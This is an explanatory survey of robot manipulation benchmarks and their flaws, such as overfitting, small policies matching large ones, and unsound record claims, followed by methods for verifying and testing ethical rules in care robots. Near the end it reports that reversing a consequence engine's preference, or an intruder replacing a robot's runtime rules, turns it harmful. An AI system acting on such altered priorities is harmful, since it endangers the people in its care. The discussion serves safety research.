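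RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks in five groups, which test generalisation, precision, memory, long sequences and unfamiliar instructions. The overall score is the average of the five group scores. There are 6 memory tasks and 12 generalisation tasks, so one memory task counts as much as two generalisation tasks. This weighting usually has little effect on the overall score. *HexaShell* (2026), which describes software that lets AI coding agents control robots, reports an example where 68.0% of attempts succeeded and the overall score was 69.9%.

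Scores in simulation rose quickly in 2026. In early July, the best policy succeeded 8.8% of the time. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that the best policy had reached 19.3% by 10 September, but that GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5% without any robot training. GPT-6 Astra used camera images to choose where to move the grippers, and it succeeded in only 4% of the precision tasks. An agent called PyRUA-Lean scored 50.4% on the 24 October leaderboard.

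Two papers then reported simulation results above the human reference of 76.0%. *HexaShell* reports 85.0% for a version with added skills, and *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports 84.4% for its own system. Neither comparison is exact, because HexaShell's evaluation used different episodes from the leaderboard's, and the results in the PyRUA-REAL table come from different random seeds.

The human reference is also easier to beat in simulation. Experts controlling the simulated robot with virtual-reality equipment succeeded in only 64% of the precision tasks. The real tasks were different, so the two human scores are not directly comparable, but awkward controls probably caused some of the failures. A system that scores 85% in simulation has therefore done better than people using those controls, but it may not handle real objects as well as a person can.

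### ArmnetBench and its low-cost robots

*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) reduces the money and labor needed for real trials. Its test stations use SO-101 arms, cost about $360 with one arm or $480 with two, and stand in cardboard enclosures. One person can supervise three stations at once, because each attempt needs only about ten seconds of resetting and scoring. Seven policies each learned 12 tasks from 50 demonstrations per task and made about 30 attempts at each task, 2,518 in total.

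π₀.₅ came first with a success rate of 47.6%, followed by its predecessor π₀ with 35.1%. Results varied widely between tasks. π₀.₅ succeeded in 86% of attempts to pass a cube between two arms and drop it in a basket, but no policy ever managed to push a cable into its holder. The gap to human performance is unknown. The benchmark includes 600 human demonstrations, but every one is a success by construction, so they don't show how often a person would fail.

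The low cost came with looser control. Operators decided when to stop each attempt, with no fixed time limit, and didn't record where they placed the objects. Some objects wore out during the tests. One camera was misaligned for every policy except MolmoAct 2, and this may have lowered the other policies' scores. All policies attempted a given task at the same station, which makes the ranking fairer, but nobody has tested whether another station would give the same success rates.

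### Benchmarks and acceptance tests

Benchmarks only rank robots. RoboArena, RoboDojo and ArmnetBench set no level of performance at which a robot is fit for use. π₀.₅ leads ArmnetBench, although fewer than half of its attempts were clean successes. An acceptance test instead checks each robot against a requirement with a pass mark, so all the robots on the market might pass, or none. For example, a buyer might require a care robot to deliver the right packet in at least 95% of attempts and never to close its gripper on a hand.

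A pass mark would also mean little without the rest of the benchmark's conditions, as the results for π₀.₅ show:

| Benchmark | Success rate of π₀.₅ |
|---|---|
| RoboDojo, simulation (July 2026) | 6.9% |
| RoboDojo, real robots (July 2026) | 12.8% |
| ArmnetBench | 47.6% |
| RoboColosseum after training on the tasks, SO-101 | 77.6% |
| RoboColosseum after training on the tasks, two-armed YAM | 93.6% |
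| RoboColosseum after training on the tasks, G1 humanoid | 0% |

Developers trained π₀.₅ separately for each benchmark, so each one tested a different version of the model. A buyer would need to find out which benchmark conditions, if any, resemble the home where the robot will work, and then run enough trials there to check whether it meets the required failure rate. NIST's test methods are more useful for this purpose because they measure one ability at a time, so a fire service can set its own minimum for each ability it needs.

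Average scores also don't distinguish dangerous failures from harmless ones. In RoboColosseum's trials with the two-armed robot, the evaluators stopped testing one policy on a drawer after a single attempt, and another, GR00T N1.7, on a microwave after nine, because continuing was unsafe. They scored the remaining attempts as zero, as if the robot had harmlessly missed the handle. GR00T N1.7 still ranked first on the SO-101. In an acceptance test for a home, one dangerous movement could be enough to reject the robot, whatever its average score.

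## What does a high benchmark score show?

A high score shows that a policy succeeds under the benchmark's own conditions. It is evidence of a more general ability to handle objects only if a policy without that ability would score badly. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan et al., 2026) checks whether this condition holds for LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0. LIBERO matters most because it is so widely used, with 79 new papers reporting results on it in March 2026 alone.

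The team ran four tests on the benchmarks, and the most popular benchmarks did worst. These tests were narrower than the ideal one, which would have compared each benchmark's ranking of policies with a ranking on a broad set of real tasks. The team didn't run that test because nobody has agreed on such a set, and retraining every policy on the same data would cost too much.

### A network that cannot read

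LIBERO's instructions are in words, so a high score seems to require understanding them. Extensive earlier training on robot data also seems necessary, because the best scores belong to large models, most of which had it. Jiang and colleagues tried a network that could not read and had no earlier robot training. It had about 90 million parameters, roughly 1% of OpenVLA's size. The network received a code for the task instead of the instruction, as if the user had pressed a numbered button rather than asking for the pasta. LIBERO's rules allow this because its instructions come from a fixed public list.

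| Benchmark | Best reported score | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 98.8% | 92.4% |
| CALVIN (tested in a new scene) | 4.78 of 5 | 3.24 of 5 |
| SimplerEnv (WidowX robot) | 97.9% | 0% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (varied scenes) | 96.1% | 59.4% |
| RoboCasa | 79.2% | 18.8% |

A small network that only imitated demonstrations came within one percentage point of the best score on three of LIBERO's four suites, so a score of 99% there doesn't prove that a policy understands language or needed a large model. The best scores used for comparison exclude policies that improved by trial and error, because the small network didn't learn that way. The network was far behind on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa, so this approach doesn't work there. It also failed completely on SimplerEnv, even though the version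 tested there was given the text of the instruction.

The LIBERO result slightly overstates the small network's performance. The team saved several versions during training, tested them all, and reported the best, which averaged 97.6% over the four suites. The final versions averaged 95.1% and came within a point of the record only on LIBERO-Object. But LIBERO has no separate set of tasks for choosing a version, and other developers also report their best one. *MemoryVLA* (2025), for example, gives success rates "at the best validation step". Choosing a version this way can raise a score without any improvement in the policy. If ten saved versions each have a true success rate of 95% and are tested over 500 episodes, the highest score will average about 96.5% by chance.

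Part of the explanation may be that LIBERO keeps the target in the same place in some tasks. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues found that LIBERO-Object's files specify a random target position within a 5 cm square, but in six of the ten tasks the target is at the same point in every test. On one task, they tried a program that ignored the camera and always reached for the average position. It succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts, but in only 10 of 30 when the position varied as specified. Given the true position, the same program succeeded in all 30 of the varied attempts. Memorising a location can therefore work on that task, though this doesn't show that any trained policy does so.

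### Which records are real improvements?

Developers often claim a record because their policy's average score is slightly higher than the previous best. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 485 of the 500 episodes in a LIBERO suite, and a new one succeeds in the same 485 and five more. If the two policies were equally good, all five differences would favour the new one 1 time in 32, so the gain is significant at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test.

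But the policies may have failed in entirely different episodes. The new one then did better in 15 episodes and worse in 10, and if the two were equally good, it would do at least that well about one time in five. The published averages are the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the gain is significant.

For each claimed record, Jiang and colleagues checked whether the lead would be statistically significant under all, some or none of the sets of outcomes consistent with the published averages. By their formulas, a lead of one or two episodes on a LIBERO suite is never significant, while a lead of eight episodes (1.6 percentage points) over a policy with 485 successes always is.

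| Benchmark | Claimed records that are provably significant |
|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

The other 80% of LIBERO records are not all false. Some leads are too small to be statistically significant, and others can't be judged from the averages alone. Even a lead that fails the test could come from a real improvement too small for 500 episodes to detect. A larger share of records pass on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, partly because fewer people have reported results on them, which leaves larger gaps between successive records.

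A statistically significant lead can still be hard to interpret. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 1,967 successes in 2,000 LIBERO episodes, or 98.35%, against a published 96.85% for π₀.₅. If π₀.₅'s score also comes from 2,000 episodes, the lead is 30 episodes, which is clearly significant by the same formulas. But like the Toyota study's intervals, the test doesn't account for luck in training. It also doesn't account for the choice of which saved version to report.

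Publishing the outcome of every episode would settle most of the undecidable cases. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies task by task on 1,506 shared tasks. When the camera had moved, one new policy succeeded at 71 tasks where its baseline failed, and failed at 9 where the baseline succeeded. For a policy built on a different model, the counts were 31 and 28, a difference that could easily be chance.

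### Moving the blocks

Suppose a robot is trained on demonstrations with packets of pasta all along a shelf, but every test puts the packet in the middle. If the robot fails when the packet is at the end, a position its training covered, its developers have overfitted it to the test. Jiang and colleagues looked for this kind of overfitting by changing a test only in ways that the training data already included.

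In the CALVIN benchmark's training data, the blocks on the table start anywhere within a certain range, but the official test uses the same few positions every time. Researchers drew new test positions from the training range and kept everything else the same. The average number of instructions completed out of five fell from 4.17 to 3.14 for X-VLA, a vision-language-action model with 0.9 billion parameters. The number of sequences in which it completed all five fell from 709 to 459 out of 1,000, which is roughly what would happen if its chance of following each instruction fell from 93% to 86%. Two older policies with lower scores also completed fewer instructions on average, by 0.75 and 0.50.

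The results on SimplerEnv are less clear. The team altered a block-stacking task in three ways for each of four policies, and six of the twelve drops in success rate were larger than chance would readily explain. The largest was X-VLA's drop from 59.7% to 31.3% when the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table. The evidence of overfitting is also weaker than on CALVIN, because the training data are recordings of a real robot and the team judged how common each situation was partly by counting words such as "tower" in the descriptions.

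Developers could also have tuned their policies to the starting positions in LIBERO's test files. To check, the team generated new positions with the same software and ran each of three policies for 10,000 episodes. Every score changed by less than one percentage point. New sequences of instructions on CALVIN also made little difference. CALVIN's problem is therefore that it tests too narrow a range, which new tests from the same range would not reveal.

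### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Two earlier studies changed LIBERO far more. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny differences in where objects start. They changed the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the goals and the surroundings. Policies that had scored above 90% fell almost to zero when the researchers moved objects or changed the goal. The best result after objects were moved was π₀.₅'s 38% on LIBERO-Goal, where OpenVLA and π₀ scored zero. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

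Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured seven kinds of change separately and built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. These are the success rates of π₀ and of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA:

| What changed | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% |
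| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% |

Some of these changes are not modest, although Fei and colleagues describe them that way. For example, the camera could move to twice its original distance. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a good deal. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate after camera changes was only 16.8%.

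OpenVLA-OFT seems to handle new wording well largely because it often ignores the instruction. On LIBERO-Object, it did about as well with no instruction. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both in the scene, it almost always failed.

A robot policy that ignores instructions on one benchmark may still follow them on another that requires it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes 21,350 episodes with one policy, which obeyed the instruction on LIBERO-Goal, where one scene has ten possible goals, and ignored it on LIBERO-Spatial, where the layout reveals the task. A benchmark can therefore be designed so that the policy needs the instruction. On *MESA* (2026), which varies the objects and their positions widely, giving π₀.₅ random instructions sharply reduced its success.

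Jiang and colleagues note that the altered scenes in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus lie outside LIBERO's training data. A policy trained on images from one camera position may fail from another because it generalises poorly, even if nobody overfitted it to the test. The robot's user is left with a failed task in either case, but the distinction matters to developers because the remedies differ. A wider test would expose overfitting to a narrow one, while poor generalisation calls for more varied training or a better method.

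Fei and colleagues raised the LIBERO-Plus score of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5% by training it on over 20,000 additional demonstrations in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% after camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% after changes to the starting pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% with changed starting poses, so the 2025 results no longer describe the best policies. But once developers train on altered scenes, a high LIBERO-Plus score is weaker evidence of generalisation, because those kinds of change are no longer new to the policy.

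### Training next to the test

SimplerEnv tests policies in simulation, and its rules don't say what training data developers must use. The usual data come from a real WidowX arm. A high score suggests that a policy can carry its skills from one setting to another if it was trained only on those data, but not if it was also trained on data from the simulator.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately exploited this. The test has four tasks with 24 fixed starting arrangements each. For every arrangement, they recorded five scripted demonstrations in the same simulator, moving objects by no more than about 2.5 mm in each direction and turning them by up to 15 degrees. They trained a separate network with 22 million parameters on each task. The four networks together succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts, or 94.8%. X-VLA's reported score was 92 of 96, or 95.8%. It has about forty times as many parameters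 as each small network and had much broader training.

The team adjusted the scripted demonstrations until the networks scored well, so 94.8% is not a fair estimate of the networks' ability. But it does show that a network can score this high without transferring any skill from real data to simulation. X-VLA may well have transferred such skill, but its score alone cannot show it. The other four benchmarks have less of this problem because their usual training data already resemble the test.

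### The case for benchmarks

A policy with a high score may still be good. Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers, and good drivers also pass such tests. A low score is often more informative than a high one, because a policy that has trained on LIBERO's tasks and still fails half of them has an obvious weakness.

Fixed tests also make results repeatable, which is difficult with real robots. But even a simulator may not repeat an episode exactly on a different computer. When the team changed only the type of processor, the simulation diverged in all ten LIBERO tasks they compared, and the robot's movements changed in five. The averages vary much less, as the tests with new starting positions showed. Jiang and colleagues consider all five benchmarks useful for finding bugs and for comparing a policy with its earlier versions.

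Benchmark rankings can also match rankings on real robots, as several studies found for SIMPLER, but there is little reason to expect this for a network trained on data very similar to the test.

### Reading a score

A score of 98% on LIBERO shows only that a policy trained on demonstrations of a set of simulated tasks can repeat those tasks in nearly identical scenes about 98 times in 100. Even this assumes that the simulator classifies successes and failures correctly. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) found simulators that counted some failures as successes and some successes as failures, and correcting these errors changed the success rates of published policies.

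Someone choosing a care robot should therefore ask what data the policy was trained on and how much the test scenes differed from it. A score of 80% in new kitchens may be worth more than 98% in a kitchen used for training. If two robots score within a point or two of each other, the buyer needs the outcomes of individual episodes to tell whether the difference is meaningful, and may do better to choose on price or safety.

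The buyer can also usefully repeat some of these tests at home by moving the pasta to another shelf, asking for the rice when both packets are in view, and asking for something that isn't there. A robot that reaches for the pasta's old place every time has probably memorised a movement, and its benchmark score is very weak evidence of how well it will perform in that kitchen.

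## Can ethical requirements be formally verified?

Engineers can prove that a model of a robot follows a given ethical policy, such as a rule about when to call for help without the user's agreement. People have to judge whether the policy itself is right, because engineers cannot prove that.

### A correct program with a bad policy

A program can apply its policy correctly and still make a terrible choice. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart-home program that could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Its policy was the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. The principle requires the good to outweigh the bad and forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.

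The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They then considered a fire at night. People need light to find their way out, so the lights are a means to their safety. Lighting the house and evacuating it has a total value of +9, but the principle forbids the plan because one step has a negative value. The program therefore did not evacuate the house.

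Each line of this model looks sensible, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved it without noticing the problem. Even the developers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights, so that the bad consequence is no longer a means to safety.

They distinguish proofs that a program applies its policy correctly from checks that the policy gives the right answer in particular scenarios. For the smart home, they tried to verify that the program always evacuates in a fire, by day or night. A model checker can run such a check over every combination of background facts in the model. But somebody must first decide the right answer, which is easy for a house fire and much harder for a real dilemma.

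### From a principle to a rule

SLEEC rules came out of an attempt to make these decisions systematically. The table follows one ALMI rule through the process that Calinescu and colleagues propose:

| Step | Example from the ALMI care robot |
|---|---|
| Principle | Respect for the user's autonomy |
| Proxy | Whether the user agrees to a call for help |
| Capability | Speech recognition that detects agreement |
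| Rule | After a fall, call within four minutes, unless the user does not agree |
| Check | Whether the rules are compatible, and whether the robot's design obeys them |

The specialists and users who write the rules also work from the robot's capabilities back to the principles they affect. For example, a camera that can detect a fall can also record the user and her visitors, which raises a privacy concern. If the group cannot find a workable combination of rules and capabilities, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues consider this a good outcome because it keeps an unacceptable robot out of people's homes.

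Most of the ethical content of a SLEEC rule is in its exceptions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rule for a nursing-home robot that opens the curtains on request. If the user is undressed, the robot must keep the curtains closed and explain why, unless she is also highly distressed, in which case it must open them.

Translating a SLEEC rule into logic requires care with the word "unless". Troquard and colleagues argue that "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" strictly specifies only what to do when the user is dressed, although it sounds like a ban on opening them when she is undressed. SLEEC rules therefore add "in which case", followed by what the robot should do instead.

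### When the fire rule meets the fall rule

ALMI's fire rule required a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Its draft fall rule prohibited a call for four minutes if a fallen user did not agree to one. Each rule was reasonable, but it was sometimes impossible to obey both.

Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, so the robot must not call before 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the fire rule requires a call by 12:03, and the robot has to break one rule or the other. If the alarm sounds at 12:02:30, the robot can obey both by calling between 12:04 and 12:04:30. The conflict therefore arises only when the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. (Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in their table of rules but as three in their explanation. These times follow the table.)

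One of their tools finds such conflicts by translating the rules into a form that a model checker can analyse, two rules at a time. Checking pairs can miss conflicts that involve three or more rules. Suppose a robot must call within two minutes of a fall, must tell the user within one minute of any call, and must not speak for four minutes after a fall. It can obey any two of these rules but not all three. A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, therefore analyses the whole set together.

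To resolve the conflict, Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds after the fall, the robot is then always allowed at least a minute to call. If the alarm sounds before the fall, the conflict can still arise when the robot is slow to call. For example, if the alarm sounds at 12:00 and the robot still hasn't called when the user falls at 12:01:30 and refuses help, the ban lasts until 12:02:30, past the deadline. A robot that calls within a minute of every alarm avoids this.

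The revised rule also includes the fix for unconscious users, so the ban now applies only to a responsive user who does not agree.

This repair weakens the rule. After one minute, the robot may call even if the user is still refusing, but the rule doesn't require it to. A robot that always overrides her after 61 seconds and one that never calls would both comply. The user loses three minutes of protection after every fall, even though a fire will hardly ever break out at the same time.

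The group could instead have kept the four-minute ban and added an exception for fire. Calinescu and colleagues describe a runtime filter that gives the smoke alarm priority over the ban. The choice depends on how much weight to give a refusal from someone with a cognitive impairment who has just fallen, which model checking cannot determine.

### Checking a design against the rule

Once the rules are compatible, engineers can check whether a design obeys them. They draw the design as a diagram with an exact mathematical meaning, and a tool searches it for violations. For the ALMI design that put the robot's current task ahead of emergencies, the tool that Calinescu and colleagues describe returned this counterexample to the original fall rule:

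| Minutes after the fall | Event |
|---|---|
| −1 | A meal is due and the user isn't busy, so the robot tells her |
| 0 | The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | The user agrees to a call, and the robot calls |

The robot calls a minute too late, and the counterexample shows two delays that contributed. The more obvious one is that the robot did not drop its task at once. After abandoning the ingredients, it also took two more minutes to establish that the user agreed. If it had asked her immediately, it could have called with a minute to spare. A result stating only that the design breaks the rule would not have revealed the second delay.

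### Predicting what each action would do

Some earlier researchers had the robot predict the consequences of its actions instead of following rules for particular events. Alan Winfield and colleagues built one such system in 2014, a "consequence engine" that simulates each possible action and scores the result for everyone involved. In the simplest version, an actor scores 0 if safe, 4 after a collision and 10 after falling into a hole. The robot normally avoids people, but it may bump into someone to keep that person out of a hole.

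Winfield's team tested the idea on e-pucks, which are small, simple robots, and used other e-pucks to stand in for people. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot always diverted it. When two did, the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine so that they could verify it with AJPF, a model checker for rational-agent programs. The new engine first keeps only the actions that do least harm to people. Among those, it keeps the ones that do least harm to the robot. A separate part of the program then picks the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

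The team placed the program in a simulated world of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person. They proved that a person never falls in if the robot believes the person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them. One of the two people never fell in, and the other did with a probability of about 72%. That figure is weak evidence about real robots, because the simulated robot could cross the whole grid in one step.

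The researchers got a more general result by testing the engine without any particular world. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine chose an action that would put a person in the hole only if all the other actions would too.

This proves that the engine follows its priorities, but the priorities may still be questionable. The engine adds up the harm to everyone in a group. With Winfield's scores, three collisions come to 12 points and one fall to 10, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole to avoid bumping into three.

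Dennis and colleagues list further limits. The engine always puts people before the robot, so it cannot let the robot move slightly too close to someone, even to save the robot from destruction. It also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones. The quality of its choices is also limited by the quality of its simulation.

### Choosing the least unethical plan

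An unexpected emergency may leave a robot with no entirely acceptable option. In 2016, Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster published ETHAN, a system for such cases. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), ETHAN assumes that testing or verification has already made the robot's ordinary behaviour ethical. In exceptional circumstances, a planner generates several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate. ETHAN then uses an ordered list of principles to determine which plan is least bad.

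Dennis and Fisher describe how the team applied this to a pilotless aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. It may have up to four places to land:

- an empty field, which violates nothing
- an empty public road, which risks damage to property
- a field with overhead power lines, which also risks damage to property
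- a field with people in it

The team checked the program's choice for every combination of available sites. For example, it chose the road only when no empty field was available. Choosing the road or the power lines violates the same principle, so the policy treats them as equally bad, although most pilots would probably prefer one.

As with BERT 2's sensor readings, the proof depends on correct input. If the planner labels a field as empty while someone is lying in the long grass, the aircraft will choose that field.

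### Enforcing ethical rules during operation

Engineers can also enforce SLEEC rules while the robot works, using a runtime monitor that can override its plans. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents one called SLEEC@run.time. The paper includes nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and diet. For example, the robot must refuse the patient food between meals and explain why, but if the patient's blood sugar is low, it must offer an approved snack and inform the nurse.

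Four academic experts reviewed the rules and mostly found them correct, but they disagreed about the principles behind a rule that forbids sharing patients' data without their consent. Two experts thought the rule protected autonomy, while a third considered it a legal requirement that did not promote autonomy. The team agreed with the third and listed the rule under privacy. The label doesn't change how the robot behaves, but it could matter later, when someone has to decide which of two conflicting rules takes priority. All four experts had published research on SLEEC methods, and the review included no patients or nurses.

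In 750 tests with random conditions, the program always produced the expected response. This is good evidence that it applies its nine rules correctly, but because the expected responses came from those same rules, the tests can't show whether the rules are good.

Enforcement took 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, which is fast enough for alerting a nurse. Evaluating the rules took under 2 milliseconds, and processing and communication took the rest. The program ran on a powerful workstation connected to the robot by Wi-Fi, so a robot's own computer might be slower. In larger artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but published rule sets are small enough for this not to matter.

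The team also tried one rule on a real humanoid called ARI. That prototype cannot yet handle time limits, so it could not have enforced ALMI's two-minute fire rule.

The rule they tried shows how much depends on the exact meaning of "unless". When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
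2. If the robot has already encouraged them, ask what they want to do.
3. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert the nurse.

In SLEEC@run.time, an exception applies only if the conditions of all earlier exceptions are also true. A patient who finishes every repetition and then reports knee pain doesn't meet the first exception's condition, so the robot shows the next exercise. In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception whose condition is true takes priority, so the robot would alert the nurse.

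De Sanctis and colleagues chose their order so that the robot would not interrupt a session just because a patient lacked motivation. They left severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program. Still, a nurse who approved the sentence in English could easily have expected the other behaviour, and the 750 tests would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

### Objections and replies

Alan Turing observed that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every conceivable situation. Calinescu and colleagues agree, and say this makes it hard to know when a rule set is sufficient. The problem is smaller for a care robot, which needs rules only for what it can do in the conditions it is meant for, and that is far less than a person can do. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) likewise consider explicit rules best suited to limited settings where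 designers can predict which decisions will arise. A designer can also add a default for everything else, such as contacting a carer. But a narrow setting does not remove the problem. ALMI's rules overlooked an unconscious user, which is not an unusual case for a robot that responds to falls.

Some researchers have tried having robots learn ethics from examples instead of writing rules in advance. This still involves choosing a moral theory. Charisi and colleagues point out that developers decide which features of a situation the system should consider. If they record the consequences of actions but leave out motives, they have largely chosen a consequentialist theory. Learned behaviour is also harder to verify than written rules.

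Another objection is that values conflict and people disagree about them. Charisi and colleagues warn that anyone who picks a set of principles for a machine settles long-standing philosophical disputes in an ad hoc way. Drechsler and Plump (2026) reply in *Formal Raising* that an explicit policy at least makes the disagreement visible. Their program compares two actions at the highest priority level where the actions differ. Their sample policy ranks preventing serious harm above privacy, so the program would disclose confidential information in an emergency. An institution with other values can reorder the principles without changing the program. If two actions violate equally many principles at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide, and a person can step in.

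Writing a policy down also makes its odd consequences easier to find. Protecting life has the highest priority in the sample policy, but non-discrimination is a "hard" rule, which comes before every priority. The program would therefore choose an action that endangers someone's life over one that discriminates, however slightly. Drechsler and Plump present the ordering only as an illustration, and a reader can spot the problem in a table of eight lines. The same preference would be much harder to find in a neural network. However, being able to inspect a policy doesn't settle whose values should prevail when a user, her family and her care provider want different things.

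A more practical worry is that the robot may misunderstand the user's answer. If the speech recogniser mistakes agreement for refusal 2 times in 100, the revised rule would never require the robot to call for help for 2 in every 100 responsive users who want it. Engineers can measure this error rate and add a rule that makes the robot ask again. If the errors were independent, asking twice would reduce the rate to 4 in 10,000, but a noisy extractor fan could well make the robot mishear both answers.

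Hearing a user's answer more accurately doesn't help a robot if the answer doesn't reflect an autonomous choice. For example, a user who is confused after hitting her head may clearly say no without understanding the question. Calinescu and colleagues raise a related problem of timing. Consent may hold for days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions several times a second, so someone has to decide how long an answer remains valid.

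Finally, an ethical robot may be easy to turn into a harmful one. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in three experiments that small changes made an ethical robot behave competitively or even aggressively. To protect people, the consequence engine has to predict which actions would hurt them. If someone reversed its preference, it would use the same predictions to choose the most harmful action.

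A proof does not protect against this, because it applies only to the version that the engineers verified. The ability to update rules increases the risk. SLEEC@run.time can load new rules while the robot is working, which is useful when a patient's needs change, but an intruder could use the same feature to replace the rules. Drechsler and Plump propose treating control over the policy as a security requirement, so that only authenticated people can change its priorities. This would keep out strangers but not a manufacturer or owner who wants the robot to do harm. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing such misuse requires governance backed by law as well as engineering.

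## How are ethical requirements tested and validated with people?

Developers usually start by listing the ways a robot could wrong the people around it. They then check each one by examining the software, consulting experts or running trials with users. They can also compare a robot's choices with people's judgements on a fixed set of cases. High agreement is useful evidence, but people can agree on a wrong answer, and a model that does well on questions about harm may still act dangerously.

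### Ethical hazards

BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices* (BSI, 2016), is a British guide to designing robots ethically. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) calls it almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. BS 8611 defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm, and the ethical risk is the probability of harm, given how often people encounter the hazard and how severe it is. The guide lists 20 hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of privacy.

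Winfield and Winkle tried the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear that talks to a child and lets the parents watch and listen through it. They judged that the child might confide in the bear without realising that her parents were listening, so they proposed that it speak in a parent's voice whenever a parent was connected. They also expected parents to rely on the bear to mind the child, and considered this dangerous enough to suggest removing the function.

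*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) looks for less obvious hazards with a technique adapted from safety engineering. A group takes each function of a machine and asks what would happen if users got more of it than they expected, or less, or the opposite. The group applied this to a function of the humanoid robot ARI that offers the user a video call when her face and activity suggest that she is lonely. For "more", they imagined her forgetting that the robot was monitoring her, preferring its company to other people's, and doubting her own feelings because it kept treating her as lonely. The 2016 guide doesn't list that last hazard. But the group consisted of the paper's five authors, so the exercise doesn't show what an older person living with ARI would worry about.

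### Choosing a check for each hazard

The article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) lists the guide's six checking methods: software verification, compliance tests, user validation, expert guidance, legal assessment, and an assessment of the robot's economic and social effects. For a care robot like ALMI's, three of the hazards might be matched to methods as follows:

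| Hazard | Example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | The camera that detects falls also films visitors | Software verification, legal assessment, user validation |
| Over-reliance | The user stops checking the hob because the robot usually reminds her | User validation, software verification |
| Deception | The user believes that the robot is fond of her | Expert guidance, user validation |

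Privacy is the easiest of the three to check. An engineer can test whether the robot deletes its images on time, and a lawyer can assess whether it may film visitors. Trials with users are still necessary, because a user may not realise that a robot has to keep watching her to notice a fall.

Over-reliance is harder to test, and Winfield and Winkle note that researchers have no agreed measure of it. A developer could have the robot occasionally skip a reminder that is harmless to miss, and count how many users notice. If 18 of 20 users notice in the first week but only 11 do after three months, they have probably come to depend on the robot. Whether that reliance is excessive depends on how often the robot really fails, so the developer also needs evidence about its reliability.

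The guide's definition of validation can miss deception. According to *Pflegeroboter*, a book on care robots, the 2016 edition defines validation as checking that a system does what its users expect. A user who wrongly believes the robot is fond of her may well find that it does everything she expects. Evaluators therefore have to ask what she believes about the robot as well as whether she is satisfied. Winfield and Winkle recommend involving psychologists or social scientists in choosing the questions and interpreting the answers.

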